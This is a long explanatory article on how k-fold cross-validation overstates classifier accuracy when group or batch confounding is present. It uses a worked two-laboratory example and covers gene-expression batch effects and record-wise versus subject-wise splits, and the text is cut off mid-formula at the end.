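# Why k-fold cross-validation overstates performance on confounded data

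## What k-fold cross-validation measures and how confounding enters every fold

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on cases it has not seen, without requiring new data. The analyst sets aside part of the sample, trains the model on the rest, scores its predictions on the part set aside, and then repeats the process with a different part. The most common form, k-fold cross-validation, divides the sample into k parts of about equal size, called folds, and tests on each in turn. Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every fold is a single case, goes back to the 1960s, and the statisticians Mervyn Stone and Seymour Geisser published the general method in the mid-1970s. Cross-validation is now routine in medicine, neuroscience, ecology and machine learning, and is often the only evidence in a paper that its classifier works.

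The cross-validation score measures performance within the collected sample. Suppose a study takes most of its patients from one hospital and most of its healthy volunteers from another. A classifier can then separate the two by recognising the hospital, perhaps through the make of scanner, and it will look like a good diagnostic test without having learned anything about the disease. The hospital is a *group*, a unit of data collection that a set of samples shares. A patient, a laboratory batch, a region or a whole dataset can also be a group. The hospital is also a *confounder*, a property associated with the label (the thing to predict) in the collected sample but not, or less strongly, where people will use the classifier. A feature that predicts the label only through the confounder is a *shortcut*. The association between hospital and diagnosis remains in every fold, so the score rises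 when the classifier exploits it.

### The procedure and its estimate

In random k-fold cross-validation the analyst works through these steps:

1. Shuffle the n samples and deal them into k folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train the model on the other k − 1.
3. Predict the label of every sample in the fold set aside, and score the predictions.
4. Do the same for each remaining fold, training a fresh model every time.
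5. Average the scores.

With 1,000 samples and five folds, each model trains on 800 samples and faces 200 new ones. Every sample serves once as a test case and four times as training material. In symbols,

CV = (1/n) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ holds the features of sample i, yᵢ is its label, f₋ᵢ is the model trained without the fold that contains sample i, and L is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, CV is an error rate, and the accuracy is one minus CV.

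The analyst usually then trains a final model on all n samples, so the cross-validation estimate describes none of the k models exactly and the final one only indirectly. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, compared two quantities it might estimate: the error of the particular model fitted to this sample, and the average error of models fitted by the same procedure to many fresh samples. For linear regression, they proved that cross-validation tracks the average better. As the sample and the number of features grow together, the estimate becomes uncorrelated with the error of the particular model. Each of the k models also trains on a little less than the full sample (90% of it when k is 10). Cross-validation therefore estimates the average error of models trained on samples of nearly this size, on new cases from the same distribution.

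Bates and his co-authors also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because cross-validation uses each data point for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Wider intervals would correct this but not a mismatch between the sample and the setting where the model is used, because the analysis assumes that past and future observations are drawn independently from the same distribution.

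### Sampled population and target population

Write x for the features of a case, y for its label and g for its group. Data collection draws cases from a joint distribution, the sampled population:

S(x, y, g) = S(y, g) · S(x | y, g).

The factor S(y, g) is the mix of labels and groups, for instance the share of all cases that are positives from one particular hospital. The factor S(x | y, g) describes what cases with a given label in a given group look like. The *target population*, T(x, y, g), consists of the cases on which the classifier has to work, and about which readers take the score as a claim. Suppose that data collection has distorted only the mix, so that S(x | y, g) and T(x | y, g) are equal, and let e(y, g) be the classifier's error rate on cases with label y in group g. Then

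error in the sampled population = Σ S(y, g) · e(y, g)

error in the target population = Σ T(y, g) · e(y, g)

overstatement = Σ [T(y, g) − S(y, g)] · e(y, g)

with each sum running over every combination of label and group. Cross-validation estimates the error in the sampled population. The overstatement vanishes if the two mixes agree, and also if the classifier errs equally often in every combination, whatever the mixes. Looking at the folds cannot reveal which case applies. When an analyst picks training and test examples at random from one sample, both follow the same distribution, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out, so the test contains no shift to detect.

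K-fold cross-validation can overstate performance on confounded data in two ways. In *group overlap*, samples from the same group land on both sides of the split. In *sample-wide association*, the confounder goes with the label throughout the collected data, including in groups the model has not seen. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list these as separate kinds of leakage, which they define as a spurious link between features and label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found leakage of one kind or another in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

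*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) isolates group overlap in a simulation modelled on identifying drones by their radio signals. Each simulated recording supplies 50 short segments with the same label. One of 20 features separates the two classes weakly, enough for an accuracy of about 0.65 at best. The other 19 hold a fingerprint of the recording that is unrelated to the class. With eight recordings per class and no fingerprint, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) scored 0.63 when Shulman split segments at random and 0.62 when he kept recordings whole. As he strengthened the fingerprint, the score under random splitting rose to 1.00, while the score on unseen recordings fell to 0.50, which is chance. Under random splitting, the model had learned which recordings were positive and then recognised their remaining segments.

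This is easy when there are few recordings. If each recording is a point in the 19 fingerprint dimensions, a theorem of Thomas Cover's shows that a flat boundary can separate 16 such points under almost any assignment of labels. A random forest needs even fewer dimensions per recording, and with 64 recordings it still scored 0.97 under random splitting. Shulman saw the same pattern in real recordings of two drone models, where the macro-F1 score (the average over classes of a measure combining precision and recall) fell from 0.74 to 0.46 once he held out whole recordings. He had only four recordings of each model, and his interval around the 0.46 is surely too narrow because it comes from resampling individual predictions. Still, the size of the drop is hard to explain any other way.

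Keeping groups whole prevents overlap between training and test folds from inflating the score, because features that identify one recording don't help on another. It can still leave associations that hold across the whole sample. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a commentary on whether medical studies should always split by patient, gives a hypothetical case in which every healthy subject in the data is younger than every subject with the condition. Ageing affects many measurements, so a classifier that has learned to detect age will do well on people outside its training set, because the patients among them are older too. Splitting by person may then make the result seem sounder than it is.

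### Two laboratories

A small example allows exact numbers. A study has 1,000 samples, each from a different person, half of them positive. Laboratory A supplied 450 positives and 50 negatives; laboratory B supplied 50 positives and 450 negatives. Every sample has one real feature, a yes-or-no measurement that matches the label 70% of the time in both laboratories. The data also carry some trace of the laboratory, such as a reagent or a calibration setting, clear enough for a classifier to tell A from B. (Processing batches leave traces of this kind in gene-expression data.) The counts are then:

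| Laboratory | Real feature | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 315 | 15 |
| A | no | 135 | 35 |
| B | yes | 35 | 135 |
| B | no | 15 | 315 |

The most accurate rule for these data predicts the more common label in each row, which is positive in both A rows and negative in both B rows. It is right for 315 + 135 + 135 + 315 = 900 samples. The real biological feature never changes the prediction, so the best classifier for this sample uses only the laboratory. For example, the odds that a sample from A is positive are 9 to 1 before the feature is considered. A "no" on the feature multiplies them by 3/7, which leaves 27 to 7, still in favour of positive.

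In random five-fold cross-validation, the classifier learns the same rule in every fold because each training set has about 360 positives and 40 negatives from A and the reverse from B. The test folds have the same proportions, so the rule scores 0.90. A classifier that uses only the real feature gets 315 + 35 + 35 + 315 = 700 of the 1,000 samples right and scores 0.70.

Suppose laboratory and label are unrelated in the target population, with a quarter of the cases in each combination. The rule that follows the laboratory misclassifies every negative from A and every positive from B, so e(y, g) is 1 for those two combinations and 0 for the others. Each of the two makes up 0.05 of the sample and 0.25 of the target population. The overstatement is 2 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.40, and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.50, which is chance level. The rule that uses the real feature misclassifies 30% of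 cases in every combination, so its overstatement is zero and its accuracy is 0.70 in both populations.

An analyst who uses cross-validation to choose between the two classifiers will prefer the laboratory rule by 20 points and deploy it, even though it is 20 points worse in use. The size of this error depends on the target. If a share q of target cases follows the sample's pattern (positives from A, negatives from B), the laboratory rule scores q and the real feature still scores 0.70, so cross-validation picks the better classifier when q is above 0.70.

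A simple check, the *group-only baseline*, would have revealed the risk. It is a classifier that receives the group, or other details of collection, and none of the content. Here it scores 0.90, the same as the classifier with access to everything. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes the same comparison for brain imaging, where the confounder might be how much a person moved in the scanner. The baseline shows that the group is enough to reach the score, but not whether a given classifier relies on it, since a classifier that scored 0.90 from the content alone would also match the baseline.

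### Holding out a laboratory, balancing the labels, testing elsewhere

*Group-held-out evaluation* tests a model only on groups that contributed no training data. In medicine, leaving out one hospital or study at a time is also called internal-external cross-validation. With two laboratories, A and B, the model is trained on A and tested on B, then trained on B and tested on A.

Training on A alone removes the shortcut, since every training sample comes from the same laboratory. But positives outnumber negatives in both A rows of the table, so the model predicts positive for every sample. Only 50 of the 500 samples in B are positive, so its accuracy there is 0.10. Training on B and testing on A also gives 0.10. In both cases the model has learned class frequencies that don't hold in the other laboratory. If the analyst gives each negative from A nine times the weight of a positive, the two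 classes count equally. The weighted tallies become 315 positive to 135 negative for "yes" and 135 positive to 315 negative for "no", so the model follows the real feature and its accuracy in B is 0.70.

The accuracy of 0.10 is correct for an unadjusted model that moves from A to B, but it combines the loss of the shortcut with a drop in the share of positives from 90% to 10%. Other scores partly separate these effects. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the positive and the negative class, is 0.50 for the model that always predicts positive. The *AUC*, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, is 0.70 within each held-out laboratory even without reweighting, because samples with a "yes" still receive higher scores than samples with a "no". The AUC falls to 0.14 when both sets of predictions are pooled into one ranking, because the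 model trained on A gives every sample from B a high score, the model trained on B gives every sample from A a low one, and most positives come from A.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found a smaller version of the same effect in data with no groups. Holding out a positive instead of a negative lowers the share of positives in the training set by 1/(n − 1), so a model that leans towards the training average scores a held-out positive slightly lower than a held-out negative. On random features and labels, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Removing one more training sample each time, with the opposite label to the held-out one, brought the AUC back to about 0.5. In the two-laboratory example, the shift in class frequencies is far larger than 1/(n − 1), and balancing the classes corrects it too.

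Holding out whole groups can also overstate performance. Suppose the same 1,000 samples came from twenty laboratories with 50 each. Ten laboratories use one brand of instrument and each supplied 45 positives and 5 negatives. The other ten use another brand and each supplied 5 positives and 45 negatives. Holding out one laboratory leaves nineteen in which brand still predicts the label, so a classifier that recognises the brand scores 0.90 on every held-out laboratory. The analyst has to group the samples by the confounder, which here is the brand. Having few groups is a further limitation. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, remark that leaving out each of three medical centres in turn yields three worthwhile experiments, but that these cannot characterise all the centres that might use the model.

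*Balanced evaluation* tests on data in which the confounder and the label are unrelated, whether by design, matching or subsampling. The smallest combinations of laboratory and label in the example have 50 samples, so a balanced subsample keeps 50 from each of the four combinations, or 200 of the 1,000 samples. On this subsample, the laboratory rule has an accuracy of 0.50 and the real feature 0.70, which are the correct values for a target population where laboratory and label are unrelated. The smaller sample reduces precision and leaves less data for training. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.70 is 0.014 with 1,000 test cases and 0.032 with 200, and a model with thousands of features would suffer more than this one from the loss of training data.

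Chyzhyk and colleagues keep more of the data by balancing only the test set and training on everything else. This measures whether a model trained on confounded data has learned something beyond the confounder, so the laboratory rule scores 0.50. When the association is strong, though, balancing the test set can use up the counterexamples. If the test set takes all 50 negatives from A and all 50 positives from B, the training set has none left and is completely confounded. Chyzhyk and colleagues also warn that if the association is too strong, their subsampling keeps choosing the same cases, which in effect leaves a single fold.

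Dockès and colleagues mention another option that keeps every case. Each held-out case is weighted by the frequency of its combination in the target divided by its frequency in the sample. Cases that fit the sample's pattern get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, and the exceptions get 0.25/0.05, or 5. The laboratory rule again scores 0.50. By the usual approximation (the squared sum of the weights over the sum of their squares), the 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to 360 unweighted ones, compared with 200 when cases are discarded. The analyst has to know the target mix to set the weights, and weighting can't help if a combination is missing from the sample.

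An *external test* uses data collected separately from the development sample. It can show how a classifier performs on data from a laboratory whose equipment appears nowhere in that sample, which no rearrangement of the sample can show. But separately collected data can have the same bias. In an example from Dockès and colleagues, patients with severe symptoms may be hard to recruit everywhere, and then every dataset shares the distortion, so an external set is "no silver bullet". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) adds that data which merely happen to be available are often misleading. For the two-laboratory classifier, a test at a third laboratory that also receives nearly all its positives from one source, on A's equipment, would appear to confirm the 0.90.

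### Why finer splitting leaves the 0.90 in place

Several standard refinements of k-fold cross-validation address other faults and do not change what the score estimates. More folds give each model a larger training set, 900 samples with ten folds and 999 with leave-one-out, but the 9-to-1 tie is present in all of them. Repeating the procedure with new random folds averages out the variation between splits. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) separates the variance of a cross-validated score into a part that comes from sampling the data and a part that comes from assigning samples to folds. At a fixed training size, the sampling part is the same for every design, so designs differ only in the noise from the split. The laboratory example has hardly any such noise, because nearly every possible partition leads to the same rule and the same 900 correct answers.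 An analyst who repeated the procedure a hundred times would report 0.90 with a spread of about zero. Baygin and colleagues write that repetition cannot turn such a stable estimate of an invalid target into the experiment the analyst wanted.

Stratifying by label gives each fold the same share of positives as the whole sample. The sample is already half positive, so weighting or stratifying on the label leaves the cross-tabulation of label and laboratory unchanged. Stratifying on both label and laboratory would, if anything, make matters worse, because it would reproduce the 450-to-50 split exactly in each fold. According to the *Cross-validation* chapter of the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, the developers introduced stratified sampling to work around engineering problems, such as folds with no cases of a rare class, not to solve a statistical one.

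Nested cross-validation uses inner folds to choose among candidate models or settings, and outer folds to score the choice on data that played no part in it. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for a different procedure, which produces confidence intervals.) The nested design removes the optimistic bias that comes from choosing and scoring on the same data. In a teaching example from Baygin and colleagues, an analyst selects features for random labels, and accuracy is 93.3% if the selection uses the whole sample but 51.7% if it happens inside the training folds. Nested cross-validation does not remove confounding, however. In the inner folds, the laboratory rule scores 0.90 and the real feature scores 0.70, so the procedure chooses the laboratory rule. The rule scores 0.90 again in the outer folds because they contain the same confounding.

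More data of the same kind would not help either. Ten thousand samples from A and B in the same proportions would only reduce the standard error of the 0.90 estimate.

### When 0.90 is the right answer

So far, laboratory and label have been unrelated in the target. Suppose instead that A serves a hospital ward and B a screening programme, that next year's samples will reach them by the same channels, and that the classifier will run only in these two laboratories. Then S and T coincide, the overstatement is zero, and users will get an accuracy of 0.90. A classifier restricted to the real feature would be 20 points less accurate, with no benefit in return.

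Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved a general form of this for squared error. Cross-validation is unbiased if each fold has the same statistical relation to its training data as future cases will have. Their example is a model with a random effect for each cluster of observations, such as a city. If the model will predict new observations from the same clusters under the same conditions, random folds give the right answer, so they criticise the common belief that correlated data always rule out the standard method. If the random effects will be new, the folds are easier to predict than the future cases. They derive a correction for this, added to the ordinary estimate, based on how the bias and variance of the predictions, and their covariance with the outcome, differ between the folds and the future use. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in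 Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the approach to classification and deep learning. The 2019 correction addresses group overlap, but it assumes that the features of future cases follow the same distribution as those in the sample. A change in the mix of laboratories and labels breaks that assumption. For example, "yes" samples from laboratory A make up 33% of the study but would make up 25% of a balanced target.

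Even an accurate 0.90 may be of little use, because anyone can reach the same score by reading the laboratory's name off the tube, without measuring anything. Chyzhyk and colleagues object for this reason to brain-scan biomarkers that merely recover a variable that is easier to measure. The score also holds only while the referral pattern stays the same.

King, Orhobor and Taylor (2021) defend cross-validation in *Cross-Validation is Safe to Use*, responding to scientists outside machine learning who distrust it. The journal *Bioinformatics* required results on an independent test set and told contributors that it would normally reject papers using leave-one-out, while a drug designer wanted test compounds chosen by date. King and colleagues reply that cross-validation and a single split into training and test data both predict performance on new data from the same distribution, and make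 the same assumptions. If future data follow a different distribution, both predictions will be equally wrong. They therefore consider it irrational to trust one method but not the other, and add that cross-validation makes fuller use of the sample.

This defence holds for random splits. Two hundred samples drawn at random from the two laboratories and held out until the end would also give about 0.90. Collins and colleagues, working in medical statistics, take a similar view. They generally advise against a single random split, and they reject the word "independent" for the held-out part because it comes from the same source as the rest. The defence is weaker against what the critics asked for, which was a test set chosen by date or one without close evolutionary relatives of the training sequences. Such a test set changes which population the test cases represent, and either a single split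 or a set of folds can make that change. K-fold cross-validation does not require random assignment. Splitting the 1,000 samples by laboratory is also two-fold cross-validation, and it gives 0.10, or 0.70 with the classes reweighted.

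## Gene expression measured in batches

Measurements of gene expression, or how active each gene in a tissue sample is, carry traces of the laboratory like the one in the worked example. A microarray, a small chip covered with probes, measures thousands of genes at once, and its readings shift with the technician, the lot of reagent and even the time of day. Laboratories process samples in batches, and all the samples in a batch share the same shifts, which biologists call *batch effects*. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, cite a survey of published data sets in which between 32.1% and 99.5% of the measured variables were associated with batch. Standard normalisation, which brings whole arrays onto a common scale, does not usually remove these shifts because their size differs from gene to gene.

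For a single gene and two batches, A and B, let δ be the true difference between positives and negatives, γ the amount by which processing in A raises the reading, and a₊ and a₋ the shares of positives and negatives that went through A. Then

expected difference between the class averages = δ + γ · (a₊ − a₋).

In the two-laboratory example a₊ is 0.9 and a₋ is 0.1, so 80% of the shift appears as a difference between the classes. If every positive comes from A and every negative from B, the difference is δ + γ, and no analysis of that sample alone can separate the two terms. A comparison of gene expression in human and mouse tissues was almost this confounded. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man reanalysed the data and found that the laboratory had run the human and mouse samples in different sequencing lanes or on different instruments. Such a design gives no estimate of the effect of species (Simply Statistics,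 *Is it species or is it batch?*, 2015). After a statistical correction for batch, the samples clustered almost perfectly by tissue, but the correction would also have removed any real difference between the species.

### A simulation in which the true error is known

Researchers seldom know which genes differ between two kinds of patient, so Soneson and colleagues simulated data in which the differences were known. They started from the expression measurements of a colon cancer trial to keep the intensities realistic, drew samples at random and assigned them to two classes of equal size. In the null setting no gene differed between the classes. In the other setting they changed the expression of a chosen part of the genes in one class. They then simulated processing in two batches by shifting some of the genes in one batch, and varied the confounding between batch and class. With no confounding,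 each batch held the two classes in equal parts. With intermediate and strong confounding, each batch held more of one class than the other, and with full confounding each class had its own batch. They generated ten data sets for every setting.

On each data set, Soneson and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier: a random forest, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes), k-nearest neighbours (a vote among the most similar training samples) and a penalised logistic regression. They selected genes with either the Wilcoxon test, which ranks each gene on its own, or the lasso, a form of regression that considers all the genes together and sets most coefficients to zero. To avoid the usual forms of data leakage, they used nested cross-validation with the gene selection inside it, and rescaled the test samples with values computed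 from the training samples. They then trained a final classifier on the whole data set and applied it to a separate validation set that was balanced between the classes and free of batch effects. The bias of cross-validation is the difference between its error rate and the error rate on this validation set.

In the null setting, the error on the validation set averaged close to 50% at every level of confounding, as it must when the classes do not differ. The cross-validated error matched it only when batch and class were unrelated, and even then it varied more between data sets. As confounding increased, the cross-validated error fell, reaching 0 with full confounding. All four classifiers gave similar results. The gap came from the genes they used. Almost none of the selected genes carried the batch effect when there was no confounding, but the share that did rose with confounding, fastest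 when genes were selected with the Wilcoxon test.

When some genes truly differed between the classes, Soneson and colleagues saw no bias in the cross-validated error with no confounding or an intermediate amount. With strong or full confounding, the classifiers again relied on genes affected by batch, and cross-validation underestimated the error. The bias was probably absent at the lower levels because a batch only loosely associated with the class predicts it poorly, so genes with a real effect can predict it better. In the two-laboratory example, the real feature could not predict the class better than the batch did.

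At low confounding, most of the genes that the lasso selected truly differed between the classes, whereas the Wilcoxon test selected many batch genes and produced worse classifiers. Soneson and colleagues suspect this is because the lasso tends to avoid genes that duplicate one another, while the Wilcoxon test gives correlated genes similar ranks and so selects them together.

### Real batches

A validation set without batch effects is an idealised test, because a new patient's sample carries the shift of its own batch. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the training data. Data files from two published breast cancer studies record the date of each microarray run, and the dates fall into clusters that can serve as batches. When a classifier is trained on one batch to predict whether a tumour carries the oestrogen receptor and tested on another with a similar mix of tumours, its median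 accuracy is at most 6 percentage points lower than within one batch. This holds across three classification methods and two ways of normalising the arrays.

The result is different if the training set takes all its receptor-negative tumours from one batch and all its receptor-positive tumours from the other. On a test set with both kinds from both batches, the classifier does well on the two combinations in its training set and substantially worse on the other two. It has again learned the laboratory rule, this time from real arrays that also contain a biological signal it could have used. Dropping the probes most affected by batch improves accuracy. But identifying those probes requires samples of both classes from both batches, which a fully confounded study lacks.

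### Correcting the batch effect before the split

Soneson and colleagues tested ComBat, a widely used method for removing batch effects. For each gene in each batch, ComBat estimates a shift and a change of scale, then adjusts the readings to undo both. It pools information across genes to make the estimates more stable in small samples. The analyst can also give ComBat the class labels so that it preserves differences between the classes, and Soneson and colleagues did this wherever batch and class were not identical. They corrected the whole data set before splitting it into folds because analysts often harmonise their data as a first step.

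The table shows how the cross-validated error compared with the error on the validation set.

| Confounding | No real signal | No real signal, after ComBat | Real signal | Real signal, after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about right | about right | about right | about right |
| Intermediate | too low | too low | about right | about right |
| Strong | too low | too low | too low | too low |
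| Full | 0 | often far too high | too low | too high |

When the data had real signal and not too much confounding, ComBat lowered the classifiers' true error and raised the share of selected genes that really differed. It did not make the cross-validated error more trustworthy in the settings where that error was biased.

Soneson and colleagues attribute the failure under partial confounding to ComBat being set to preserve class differences. Part of the batch shift coincides with class, and ComBat may leave that part in the data because it cannot separate it from biology. Error in estimating the batch shift has a similar effect. Suppose the two-laboratory study were a tenth of its size, with 45 positives and 5 negatives from A and 5 positives and 45 negatives from B, and a gene unrelated to the disease had readings with a standard deviation of 1 within each laboratory. To separate laboratory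 from class, the correction has to compare samples of the same class across laboratories, 45 against 5. Ordinary least squares, which ComBat refines, estimates the laboratory shift with a standard error of 0.33. Any error in that estimate moves 45 of the 50 positives one way relative to 45 of the 50 negatives, so the corrected data contain a spurious gap between the classes with a typical size of 0.8 × 0.33, or 0.27, in addition to ordinary sampling noise.

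That gap is the same in every fold because the correction came before the split. A gene that separates the classes in the training folds will tend to separate them in the test fold too, although it has nothing to do with the disease. One gene with a gap of 0.27 is a weak predictor, but a microarray measures thousands of genes, and gene selection picks those with the largest gaps. The correction also used the test samples' labels to set their values, which is impossible for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown.

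Full confounding produces the opposite error. Batch and class are the same variable, so ComBat cannot remove one while preserving the other, and Soneson and colleagues ran it without the class labels. Run this way, ComBat makes each gene's average roughly equal in the two batches, and therefore in the two classes.

Suppose there are ten positives, all from A, and ten negatives, all from B, and that after correction a gene averages 0 in both. Five-fold cross-validation holds out two positives and two negatives at a time. If the two held-out positives happen to average −0.4, the other eight must average +0.1, since all ten add up to zero. If the two held-out negatives average +0.4, the other eight average −0.1. Positives therefore have the higher average in the training data, so the classifier puts its threshold at 0 and labels readings above it positive. It tends to call the held-out positives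 negative and the held-out negatives positive.

With k equal folds and class averages forced to be equal, the gap between the classes in the test fold is −(k − 1) times the gap in the training folds. Selecting the genes with the largest training gaps therefore selects those with the largest reversed gaps in the test fold. The leave-one-out bias that Austin and colleagues found comes from the same kind of constraint, applied to class frequencies instead of a gene's average. The reversal disappears on the validation set. In the null setting, the classifiers were right half the time on that set, but their cross-validated error made them look worse than guessing.

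Estimating the correction from the training samples alone stops test samples from influencing it. Hornung, Causeur and Bernau study this approach, known as addon adjustment, for predictions from one study to another, using 34 microarray data sets. Their procedure normalises the training data without reference to the test data and carries the estimated parameters over to the new samples. It would remove the reversal in the example above, but it could not recover the lost signal, because a correction that equalises the two batches in the training folds leaves the classifier no average difference to learn from. (Regressing out a confounder inside the folds, a common practice in brain imaging, has further difficulties of its own.)

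Batch effects are also hard to correct when a classifier is put to use. *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, published in 2014, points out that existing corrections suit population studies, whereas clinics are beginning to analyse patients' samples one at a time. A single sample does not show how its batch has shifted. If a full batch holds mostly one class, centring it on zero would erase some of the difference between classes that the classifier needs. The review *Why Batch Effects Matter in Omics Data, and How to Avoid Them* lists this mistaking of biological differences for batch effects among the newer problems with correction, along with the false effects and optimistic model evaluations that misapplied corrections produce.

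### The same tumours measured twice

Soneson and colleagues simulated their batch shifts, and real ones may be less regular. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York produced real shifts by measuring the same 192 tumours twice, 96 endometrial and 96 ovarian, with arrays that detect microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. In the first round, one technician handled every array in a single run, and the team spread the two tumour types evenly over the arrays. In the second round, two technicians worked in several batches and took the samples in the order the hospital had collected them, as laboratories often do.

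The first measurement of a tumour approximates its biology, and subtracting it from the second gives an estimate of how handling affected that array. In *Cautionary note on using cross-validation for molecular classification*, Qin, Huang and Begg (2016) reassigned tumours to arrays by computer and added each tumour's biology to the handling effect of its new array, a method they call virtual rehybridization. This let them create a confounded study and a balanced one from the same tumours and handling effects. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error rate when handling was confounded with tumour type, and normalising the data sometimes made the underestimate worse. When the assignment was balanced, the cross-validated error was unbiased.

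In *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification*, Huang et al. (2018) trained classifiers on 64 tumours of each type and tested them on 32 others of each, using only the biological part of the test measurements. In the confounded design, 90% of the first 64 arrays and 10% of the last 64 went to endometrial tumours, nearly the same proportions as in the two-laboratory example. Huang et al. halved the differences between the tumour types to make the task about as hard as a typical one. A classifier that assigns each tumour to the nearest average profile had a median error of 20.3% when trained on data without handling effects and 25.0% when trained on data with them. Median normalisation, which moves every array to the same median, reduced the error to 20.3%, and two other normalisation methods reduced it to 23.4%.

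These modest losses grew when the researchers added a constant to the handling effects of half the arrays, as might happen if the laboratory started with unequal amounts of RNA. The error rose to 48.4%, almost chance, and median normalisation again reduced it to 20.3%. This recovery is unsurprising, because median normalisation removes exactly this kind of constant, one added to every marker on an array. Normalisation did not help the lasso classifier at the original level of handling effects, where the median error was 17.2% without normalisation and between 20.3% and 21.9% with it.

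Cross-validation overstated performance after all three normalisation methods, even where normalisation had improved the classifier. Huang et al. suggest that normalisation compresses the variation in the training data, which then no longer resemble the test data. The methods also adjust each array as a whole, which probably adds to the problem because it leaves behind shifts specific to single markers, and the 90-to-10 tie remains in every fold.

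In the paired design, each array's estimated handling effect also contains the random noise of two measurements, and the simulation assumes that handling and biological effects add. All the data come from one laboratory and one type of array. But the most important comparison here, between confounded and balanced assignment, uses the same estimates on both sides, and cross-validation was not over-optimistic under balanced assignment or on the uniformly handled data. It was therefore over-optimistic because handling was confounded with tumour type.

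### Assigning samples to batches

With balanced assignment, a₊ equals a₋ in the formula at the start of this section, so the batch term drops out of the difference between the classes however large γ is. The batch still adds noise. An analyst can reduce it by centring each batch, which is harmless here because every batch holds the same mix of classes.

In the first round of tumour measurements, the arrays came on slides of eight, in two rows of four. Each slide received four endometrial and four ovarian tumours, with one of each type in every column and two of each in every row. The team used each of the six layouts that meet these conditions on four of the 24 slides, so neither the slide nor the position on it predicted the tumour type. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published *PRECISION.array*, software that lets other analysts repeat the comparison with confounded, stratified or blocked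 assignments and with their own classifiers.

Balancing batches requires hardly any extra measurement, but the laboratory needs to have the samples together and know their labels before it starts. A study that collects diseased tissue first and looks for matching controls a year later can balance its batches only if it stores the tissue and processes everything at the end. If the outcome is still unknown, as with survival after treatment, *Study design and data analysis considerations*, a case study of ovarian cancer, recommends assigning samples at random and then checking for handling effects. Its data still showed signs of confounded handling after uniform processing and randomisation.

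Chance alone can confound batch with class in small studies. If a laboratory randomly assigns ten positives and ten negatives to two batches of ten, the probability that the positives split 7 to 3 or more unevenly is about 18%. At 7 to 3, a₊ − a₋ is 0.4, so the difference between the classes includes 40% of the batch shift.

Balanced processing also can't remove confounding that arose before the samples reached the laboratory. If the patients' blood came from one hospital and the volunteers' from another, differences in storage or in the time before freezing will be confounded with the diagnosis, whatever order the arrays are run in. Balanced processing can't fix confounding in data sets that researchers download and merge, either. Soneson and colleagues describe a study that combines its own patients with a public data set of healthy volunteers, so diagnosis and data source are fully confounded.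 The analyst can then only look for other studies that contain both classes, or accept that the question can't be answered with this sample.

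## Repeated recordings from the same patients

A gene-expression study usually measures each person once, but a study that uses phones, wristbands or scalp electrodes can collect hundreds of records from each person. If the task is diagnosis, all of one person's records carry the same label. A patient is then like a batch that contains only one class, and any feature that identifies the patient also predicts the diagnosis. Shuffling these records into folds, which medical researchers call a *record-wise* split, creates the group overlap described earlier. A *subject-wise* split keeps all of a person's records on the same side, so it is group-held-out evaluation with the person as the group.

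*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease that uses only walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes 10 records, and nobody's speed varies. Suppose the classifier learns that patients walk more slowly. When a subject-wise split holds out the slower healthy person, the only healthy person left in the training data walks at 1.0, so 0.4 looks like a patient's speed. When it holds out the faster patient, the only patient left walks at 0.2, so 0.6 looks healthy. The classifier gets only the fastest and slowest people right, an accuracy of about 50%. Under a record-wise split, the training data contain other records at exactly 0.4, all labelled healthy, and accuracy is 100%. But the classifier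 has only learned the labels for four speeds, which doesn't help it classify a fifth person.

### Phones, a simulation and 62 papers

Saeb and colleagues compared the two splits on public recordings from 30 people who carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked, and climbed up and down stairs. Each of the 10,299 records summarises 2.56 seconds of motion in 561 features, which a random forest used to classify the activity. With a record-wise split, the error was about 2%, whether the data came from two people or thirty. With a subject-wise split, it was 27% for two people, fell to 9% for thirty, and levelled off at about 7% with more folds. Identity alone does not predict the activity in this task, because everyone performed all six. The record-wise classifier did better because it had learned how each person sits and climbs.

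To find out what drives the gap, they simulated a diagnostic study in which the value of feature n in record r from person s is

y(s, r, n) = a · β(s) + b · u(s, n) + c · v(s, r, n) + d · ε(n).

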